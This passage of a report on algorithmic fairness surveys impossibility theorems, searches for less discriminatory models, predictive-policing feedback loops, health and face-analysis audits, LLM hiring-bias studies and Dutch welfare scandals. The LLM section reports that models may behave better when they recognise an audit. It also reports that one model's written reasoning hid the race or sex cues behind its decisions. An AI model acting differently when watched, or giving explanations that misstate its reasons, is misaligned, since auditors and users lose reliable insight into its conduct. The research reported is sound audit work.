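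Chouldechova calculated that equalising both false positive rates and precision across races in Broward County would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She preferred, at least in some cases, to let precision differ. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that she reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. "You would have to treat people differently," she told the reporters. One way to do so is to set a separate cutoff for each race, but people who oppose sorting by protected traits would reject that. Broward County officials said they had not made any changes.

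The headline's word "inevitable" is a little too strong for the COMPAS gap. With equal precision and different base rates, some imbalance in errors had to exist, but not this much. If COMPAS had had the same precision for Black defendants as for white ones, and had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants, not 45%. The rest of the difference arose because the tool flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, because of how it scored people and where the reporters put the cutoff.

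A second proof deals directly with scores, which are what COMPAS produces. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first is a strict form of calibration, in which a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of having the trait in either group. The other two concern balance. One requires people with the trait to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for people without the trait.

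Calibration and balance conflict when, for example, one group has a base rate of 0.5 and another has a base rate of 0.3. Let *x* be the average score of people with the trait and *y* the average score of people without it. Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. A base rate of 0.5 gives 1 − *x* = *y*, and a base rate of 0.3 gives 3(1 − *x*) = 7*y*. Both equations hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so everyone with the trait must score 1 and everyone else must score 0.

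The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a tool could satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though such a tool would be useless. The theorem holds for any way of producing scores, including a panel of human experts, so a court can't avoid it by dropping the software. It assumes that the recorded outcomes are the right ones.

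### Ways around the conflict

Several later papers accept the proofs but question how much they matter in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) points out that hardly anyone needs rates to match exactly. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%. If a tool has 60% precision and catches 60% of true cases in both groups, the false positive rates are 40% and 27%. If precision is instead 65% in the first group and 60% in the second, and the tool catches 60% of true cases in the first and 65% in the second, the false positive rates are 32% and 29%. No gap on any of the three measures then exceeds five percentage points.

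Such a model is mathematically possible, but the available data may not be enough to build one. Bell and colleagues tested this on five real datasets and reported many models that met all three standards within a small margin, even when base rates differed moderately. Such models were often easier to find when the institution had few places to fill.

The conditions are harder to reconcile when base rates differ more. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the same concessions leave false positive rates of 32% and 19%. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved a version of this: a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Someone still has to decide how large a gap to accept. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on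 the use. A ten-point gap in a tutoring programme means some extra pupils get help they didn't need, while in a jail it means that one more person in ten who posed no risk is detained.

Another reply separates the score from the decision. Penn and Patty (2026) explain in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that Reich and Vijaykumar showed a calibrated score can sometimes feed a decision rule with equal error rates. A judge could then trust that a score of 0.7 means the same for everyone, while the court detained defendants who would not reoffend equally often in each group. But Chouldechova's formula also applies to the detentions, so if base rates differ between groups and error rates are equal, the share of detainees who would have reoffended must differ too.

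Penn and Patty change a different assumption in the proofs, that base rates are fixed. People may behave differently if they know how an institution will classify them. For example, a tax office might flag 60% of evaders and 20% of honest taxpayers, and fine everyone it flags $100. Honesty then saves a taxpayer $40 on average, so people will comply if it costs them less than that. If compliance costs more in one group, fewer of its members will comply. The office could raise that group's fine to $150, which makes honesty worth $60, and keep adjusting until both groups comply equally often. Base rates are then equal, and the conflict disappears.

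The drawback is that two people with the same flag pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty acknowledge this and don't recommend the arrangement, though they note that some governments already scale fines to income. They also identify a broad set of circumstances where equal fines would work. The method suits tax compliance better than pretrial detention, where it could mean longer jail terms for one race.

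More recent mathematical work has found both an exception to the conflict between fairness measures and a broader version of it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs a stylised case in which an imperfect model satisfies calibration and balance although the groups' average outcomes differ. The model is a regressor, meaning that it predicts a quantity, and the short proof above still rules this out for yes-or-no traits. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the conflict from particular combinations of measures to every finite checklist of them. A court therefore can't avoid the choice by writing a longer list of tests, which supports the warning about the formalism trap.

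### Many models, one choice

The impossibility proofs describe what no model can do, but developers still have a good deal of freedom because many models can be equally accurate and select different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the call-centre company, and 50 of each would do the job well. One model wrongly advances 15 men and wrongly rejects 5, while it wrongly advances 5 women and wrongly rejects 15, so 60 men and 40 women get interviews. Another model makes 10 errors of each kind in each group, so 50 men and 50 women get interviews. Both models make 40 mistakes in 200 decisions and are therefore 80% accurate, but the first falls below the four-fifths guideline and the second selects men and women at the same rate.

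Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because chance affects which records go into the training set, the order in which the program reads them, and the random numbers it starts from. A company that trains only one model is still choosing among the possible models, but without comparing them.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black and colleagues, draws a legal conclusion from this, which Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues summarise in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025). A company accused of disparate impact typically answers that its model is as accurate as possible, that it needs this accuracy, and that it can't avoid the disparity without losing accuracy. The last claim is false if equally accurate models with smaller disparities exist. Black and colleagues therefore want the company to search for such models before it uses a model, rather than wait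 for a plaintiff to find one at the last stage of a lawsuit. The company is better placed to search because it controls the training.

Dai, Black and colleagues studied how much fairness improves when a model is chosen by deliberate search instead of picked arbitrarily from the accurate ones. They treated every possible pattern of yes-or-no predictions on a set of *N* records as a model, which gives 2 to the power *N* models, and compared those within a small margin of the best accuracy. Models drawn at random from this set were much less fair than the fairest ones in it. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of searching, because no ordinary training method could produce some of these models. They also found that the set grows very quickly as the margin widens, but that with large datasets the average model in it is less accurate than the best by about the whole margin, so a company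 that says it can tolerate a 1% loss of accuracy should expect to lose about 1%.

Multiplicity can make individual decisions arbitrary. If two equally good models disagree about an applicant, her rejection depends on something like a random starting number. Searching for a model with lower disparity improves the figures for her group but may leave the decision about her just as arbitrary.

### The limits of a search

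Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine what a court could reasonably expect. They first show that a plaintiff can nearly always produce a model that looks better on existing data. For example, a rule could select everyone in the company's old records who turned out well, along with every recent applicant. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and produces no disparity among recent applicants, but no employer could use it. Ordinary models can fail in the same way if they memorise their training data.

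Held-back test records normally guard against overfitting, but in a lawsuit none remain. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory algorithm. Their definition requires that a court could reasonably project that the alternative will be at least as accurate on future applicants and have a significantly smaller disparity. If two alternatives have the same results, the simpler one deserves more trust.

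Timing causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a lender finds two models equally good, picks one arbitrarily, and learns a year later that the other would have produced a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think the data available before launch are the better basis for judging whether the lender did wrong, but that the lender should use all the data, including the past year's, to decide which model to use from now on. They leave courts to resolve this tension.

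Companies might reply that a fairer model can't exist or would be impossible to find. Laufer and colleagues consider both objections weak. The earlier groups of 1,000 illustrate the problem with the first objection, if the trait is now repaying a loan. A perfect model would approve 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. Approving another 200 in the second group would equalise the approval rates but wrongly approve 200 of the 1,200 people who would default. If the lender's utility is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad ones, this version scores 0.83 out of 1. A model with precision and catch rates of 0.6 in both groups scores only 0.33, so some other set of decisions would be equally useful and have no disparity. Reducing disparity requires giving up accuracy only when a model is already extremely accurate. However, a real lender may be unable to find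 such a set of decisions, because it doesn't know in advance who will repay.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the least discriminatory one, which is enough if the law requires only significant improvements.

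Laufer and colleagues found less dramatic effects in their experiments. They trained thousands of models on each of two standard datasets, then repeatedly drew up to 100 and kept the one with the smallest disparity. On American census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000, disparity on fresh records fell by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. One type of model also became more useful, and another became less so. On a small German credit dataset with little initial disparity, there was no significant reduction. The search often passed over the model that later proved to have the lowest disparity, so they warn against punishing companies simply for having rejected such a model.

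### When to stop

A company could retrain its model indefinitely in search of a less discriminatory one, and sceptics in the lending industry have complained that nobody said how much searching was enough. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule. The company trains one acceptable model after another and keeps the one with the smallest disparity so far. Before each new attempt, it calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement, and it stops when the limit is too small to justify the cost.

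The limit on the expected gain from another model is the largest possible improvement multiplied by an upper limit on the chance that the model will beat the best so far. Without further assumptions, the largest possible improvement is the entire current disparity. After *t* models, the upper limit on the chance is 1 − [(*t* − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1)), where δ is the risk of error the company accepts. Suppose the best model has a disparity of ten percentage points and δ is 5%. After 101 models the chance is at most 7.3%, so another attempt should gain no more than 0.73 points. After about 1,000 models, the limit on the gain drops below 0.1 points. The guarantee holds whenever the company stops, so it can look at the results as it goes without invalidating them. With limited test data, the guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much the best model's measured disparity understates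 its true disparity.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional one brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent. Because the rule is cautious, it generally continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and in some cases for more.

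The company still has to set the threshold, which is the cost of training one model divided by the value it places on each one-point reduction in disparity. Officials haven't settled this either. The US housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. Computing may be the smallest part of the total cost. Hays and colleagues trained about four million small models for roughly $165. At that price, a company that set its threshold at a tenth of a point based on computing costs alone would be valuing a one-point reduction in disparity at $0.0004. Commercial models use far more data, cost more to train and may vary less, so these results can't be applied to them directly.

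A certificate of this kind covers one training procedure. A company could search thoroughly among models that predict length of service without considering whether another target variable would be fairer. Barocas, who helped make the original case for searching, co-wrote both technical papers, and neither presents retraining as the whole duty. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a comparison of different families of models, which they consider less resource-intensive than adjusting one family at length. Samad and several co-authors work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group. They report that one of their earlier projects, which changed the training method itself, reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% with no loss of accuracy.

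### Records that feed on themselves

Both the impossibility proofs and the search for better models start from a fixed set of records, but in policing, the decisions help to create the records. Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined this in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), which simulated predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will occur. They ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a statistical imitation of the city's residents.

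In Lum and Isaac's study, estimated drug use was spread across the city, but police records were concentrated in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of recorded crimes in targeted areas by 20%, and fed those records back into the algorithm. It assigned steadily higher probabilities of crime to the areas it had already picked.

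The simulation shows what one algorithm would do with one kind of record. The 20% figure is an assumption, and a survey of drug use is an imperfect measure of drug crime, which also includes dealing. The simulation doesn't show whether the loop was peculiar to Oakland or would arise anywhere.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, uses a model simple enough to analyse. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The balls represent the crime records, so a neighbourhood with more recorded crime gets more patrols.

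Suppose neighbourhood A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, though a patrol in either has the same 50% chance of finding a crime. Each round in the table is 100 patrols, and the figures are averages.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes found | 30 | 20 |
| New total if police add every crime | 90 (60%) | 60 (40%) |
| Crimes added under the correction | 12 | 12 |
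| New total under the correction | 72 (58%) | 52 (42%) |

Without the correction, A's share stays at 60%, and the new records seem to confirm the old ones. The result is worse if crime really is slightly more common in A. If patrols find a crime half the time in A and 40% of the time in B, a sensible department might split its patrols five to four. Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn instead fills almost entirely with A's colour, so B gets almost no patrols despite having four-fifths as much crime.

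Their correction discounts crimes from places the police visit often. When officers find a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the crime to the record only if its colour differs from the first. In the table, that keeps 40% of A's crimes and 60% of B's, or 12 from each. Over repeated rounds, the shares move towards 50%. When crime rates differ, heavier patrolling and heavier discounting cancel out, and the shares approach the five-to-four split. The department can do this by changing only the data that go into the forecasting software, without opening or altering the software itself.

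Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers are. A forecast of burglaries, which victims often report, should therefore be affected less than a forecast of drug offences. But Ensign and colleagues found that the loop persists as long as the police also add crimes they discover on patrol to the data.

The correction also relies on simplifications. The model holds crime rates constant, so patrols have no deterrent effect, and it aims to patrol in proportion to crime, a policy that a city could reject. It also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in either neighbourhood. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in A, they will find more crime there, and the corrected records will overstate crime in A relative to the other neighbourhood. To detect this, a city would need information from outside the police,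 such as the health survey Lum and Isaac used.

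## Audits of systems in use: the choice of target and the make-up of data

Unlike police departments, hospitals often have a second measure of what their software is meant to predict. Insurance claims show what each patient cost, and medical records show how ill the patient was. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the two for a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. They found a large racial disparity and traced it to the algorithm's target variable.

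### Cost as a proxy for illness

The algorithm served "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for the people who need the most care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims to produce a risk score for the next year. It did not use race. If a patient's score was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

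At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure too, since people have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

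The algorithm was nevertheless good at predicting medical spending, its actual task. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the scores against cost would have found them well calibrated for both groups.

Spending understated Black patients' needs. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. More of the spending on them went to emergency visits and dialysis, and less to surgery and specialists. Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish the reasons for these differences from their data. They suggest obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and cite earlier research on Black patients' lower trust in the health system and on how doctors perceive Black patients.

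An invented example shows how accurate predictions can lead to unequal care. A hospital has two groups of 100 patients who are equally ill. Each chronic illness adds $3,000 a year to the cost of a patient's care in group A but only $2,000 in group B, whose members find it harder to get appointments. The model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

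| Chronic illnesses | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | 30 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | 20 | $18,000 | $12,000 |

The programme admits 50 patients from group A and 20 from group B. A patient in group A needs four illnesses to get in, while a patient in group B needs six. Comparing error rates would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts cost without error. Comparing admission rates would show a difference, but the developer could reply that more patients in group A do have high costs. If the model predicted illness instead, the 70 places would go to all 40 patients with six illnesses and 30 of the 60 with four, or about 35 patients from each group.

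### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the disparity in the real programme by simulating its removal. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model can only estimate. The team therefore also trained three models on the hospital's data, using the same method but different targets, and examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

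| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it was a less discriminatory alternative in the legal sense depends on the programme's purpose.

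The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The test used past records, and the developer had not yet deployed a new version when the study came out.

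*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the same programme to examine how the choice of risk factors as model inputs affects selection when the target is a flawed proxy. For example, including distance from a specialist clinic might improve a model's predictions of cost, because people who live far away use less care, but it could also make the model worse at finding people who are ill.

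### Faces missing from the test data

A model can have a suitable target and still fail people who rarely appear in its data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that these binary labels leave out many people, but the products offered no others.

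Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to finding differences by skin colour. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, the figures were 86.2% and 7.4%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin colours.

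A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers combined the three lightest types into one group and the three darkest into another. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each include many shades of skin. The table shows the share of faces that each product misclassified in spring 2017.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
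|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software was 93.7% accurate overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of the women with darker skin and none of the men with lighter skin. An overall error rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new benchmark, so they contributed 0.213 × 20.8, or 4.4, of Microsoft's 6.3 percentage points of error. With the same error rates but the group sizes of IJB-A, they would have contributed 0.9 points, and the overall error rate would have been about 2.2%, roughly a third of the rate on the new benchmark.

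Breaking the results down by gender or skin tone alone would also have understated the gap. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for everyone with darker skin, around half the rate for darker-skinned women.

Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, because the European pictures tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African photographs, which were of consistently good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. In that set, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the women with darker skin and nobody else.

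The companies did not disclose their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer its effect. They suspected that it lacked facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that are more common among people with darker skin. They showed that the products failed one group and that this failure counted for little in standard test sets.

These error rates do not describe current software. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose face analysis, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification. The study also did not test face recognition, which matches a face to an identity, so accuracy in that task has to be measured separately.

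### Language models as recruiters

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process a whole application and respond in text, so an employer can use one to screen candidates without training a model on its own records. Researchers test these models with applications that are identical except for the candidate's name, much as economists tested employers in Boston and Chicago. The results vary far more than those for the health algorithm or the face software.

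Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to decide, "yes" or "no", whether invented candidates for real job postings should get a telephone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was typical of Black or white Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1% of the total. In a comparable experiment with large American companies, the gap in favour of white names was 1.6 percentage points.

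Of the models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured white names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias in the later stages of training and then improved their methods. But the claim that older models favoured white men is based on a single model.

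Other experiments with similar models had partly different results. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that An and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a pass mark of 80, Black women would have been 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. An auditor who compared only Black and white averages could have missed these differences because they partly cancel out.

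GPT-3.5 thus appeared to favour men when it answered yes or no and women when it gave scores. The two teams tested different résumés and may have used different versions of the model. Even so, an employer can't assume that a result for one task will hold for another.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications for teaching posts in a large public school district. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The researchers, too, suspect that the later stages of training caused this, but present it as a hypothesis.

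Another type of language model ranks résumés by how closely their numerical representations match that of a job description. In tests, three such models showed a strong bias in the more familiar direction. According to the University of Washington, they favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) also emphasises the disadvantage for Black men.

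### When the prompt changes the result

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined how the form of a test affects its outcome. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or rejected, and ranked job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose names suggested different races and sexes. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

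A candidate's place in the list affected the rankings at least as much as race did. The candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect in standardised terms, although the data were too noisy to show that the list effect was larger. An employer could reduce this arbitrariness by shuffling the list.

The lack of a clear racial gap is more informative for hiring than for the other two uses, because additional hiring tests ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 positions. The tests could not reliably detect penalties smaller than 0.13 positions in lending or 0.23 positions in medical triage.

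A model that recognises an audit might behave better than usual. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them all equally, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie doesn't prove that a model was hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore gave candidates applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level. When asked an open question about these disguised tests, the models identified them as bias tests only 2% of the time.

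The researchers also caught an error in their own work, which shows that an audit's data can mislead in the same way as the data it is supposed to examine. In one set of tests, changing the wording of the request seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the candidates with Black names had different applications from the others. When the researchers compared both groups using the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

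These tests used short, simple prompts, which may be too easy. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias with simple prompts that included a warning against discrimination. It also tested prompts that kept the warning but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

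Small changes to the instructions made these gaps disappear or return. GPT-4o, Gemini and a Claude model showed no measurable racial gap when they had to reason in writing before deciding. The gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also removed Meta's language about diversity to see whether it was responsible for the gap, but this made little difference.

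In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but neither trait appeared in its written reasoning. Comparing matched applications revealed this bias, which a recruiter could not have detected from the explanations.

Bias can also depend on the wording of the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with publicly available parameters. Adverts that stressed assertiveness lowered the models' recommendations for women, and more communal language partly reversed this. Adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates more. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Real applications seldom contain such a label, so the experiment may overstate the effect in practice.

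The adjectives in a résumé can matter as much as the name. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping education, skills and work history the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five mostly older models, each acting as a junior and then a senior recruiter, gave the male versions salary estimates 1% to 3% higher on average. GPT-3.5 was one of the five, so it favoured men in this task too.

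Because the male and female versions differed in several ways, Keita and colleagues ran a second experiment on 300 résumés to separate the causes. They paired male and female names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions. For DeepSeek in the junior role, the name, title and pronouns accounted for 1.5 points of the male version's 2.5% advantage, and the descriptions accounted for the other 1.0. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0% and the name had no clear effect. Removing names from applications would therefore help with DeepSeek but do little for GPT-4o-mini.

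### From a disparity to its cause

The depth of an audit depends largely on what the auditors can see and change. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on the health algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and on the patients' later illnesses, so they could change the target and measure the effect. Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photographs to finished products.

Researchers who have a language model's parameters can do more than test it with different names. To find the cause of the racial gap, Karvonen and Marks examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They averaged the activations separately for inputs associated with Black people and with white people, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" that represents race. As the model processed an application, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two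 averages. If the averages were at 2 and 6, every application would move to 4.

This usually reduced the gap to less than 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned a historically Black college. This success is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race contributed to their decisions. The change slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer that rents a closed model has no access to its activations, so it can't make this correction itself.

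None of these language model studies tested a finished hiring product on an employer's real applicants. A supplier adds instructions and software to the model, an employer adds its job adverts and cutoffs, and recruiters decide what to do with the results. The studies therefore can't establish whether a particular product, such as the Workday software that is the subject of a lawsuit, discriminates.

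An audit can also identify a technical choice without explaining the reasons for it. Predicting cost was common in the health industry, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Saving money was also one of the programme's aims. These facts make the choice understandable, but scores and patient records can't show who proposed cost as the target, whether anyone objected, or what other options the company considered.

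Scores alone also cannot show what happens to the people who receive them. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the hospital's yearly patient records, although the threshold for automatic identification was the top 3%. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. Doctors' decisions and administrative rules therefore did little to correct the algorithm's bias, but the data do not separate their effects.

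## Three Dutch welfare systems and what investigators found

Three Dutch authorities used risk scores to look for errors and fraud in benefit claims, and the care they took over fairness varied widely. The national tax authority used nationality to help choose which parents to check. Rotterdam wrote a test for bias but never ran it. Amsterdam tested repeatedly, consulted welfare recipients and stopped its project when the results were poor.

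### The childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance from the Tax and Customs Administration, which pays in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. By one common count, the agency wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports nearly 35,000 over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

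Parents came under suspicion in two ways. Software scored applications for the risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and staff examined those with high scores. Fraud teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients before anyone had shown that a particular parent had done anything wrong. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, not nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

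It is hard to say how much of the damage the software caused. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives an algorithm "a leading role", but the newsroom's earlier study of Rotterdam called the extent of that role unclear. The earlier description is safer, because the totals don't separate parents whom the software picked from those whom officials found through their agencies.

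Under the recovery rules, a parent who could not account for a small part of her costs could lose the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019. Suppose officials check 10% of parents in one group of 1,000 and 5% in another group of the same size, and a fifth of those they check received €12,000 but can't document €300 of their costs. Officials would demand €240,000 from 20 parents in the first group and €120,000 from 10 in the second. If they recovered only the undocumented €300 from each parent, the totals would be €6,000 and €3,000. Biased selection doubles the first group's loss, and the recovery rule multiplies both groups' losses by forty.

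Complaints did little to stop this. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, warned that it had acted wrongly, but her superiors disregarded her advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. The Data Protection Authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for redress.

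### Rotterdam's risk model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to send in bank statements, and others had home visits at which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

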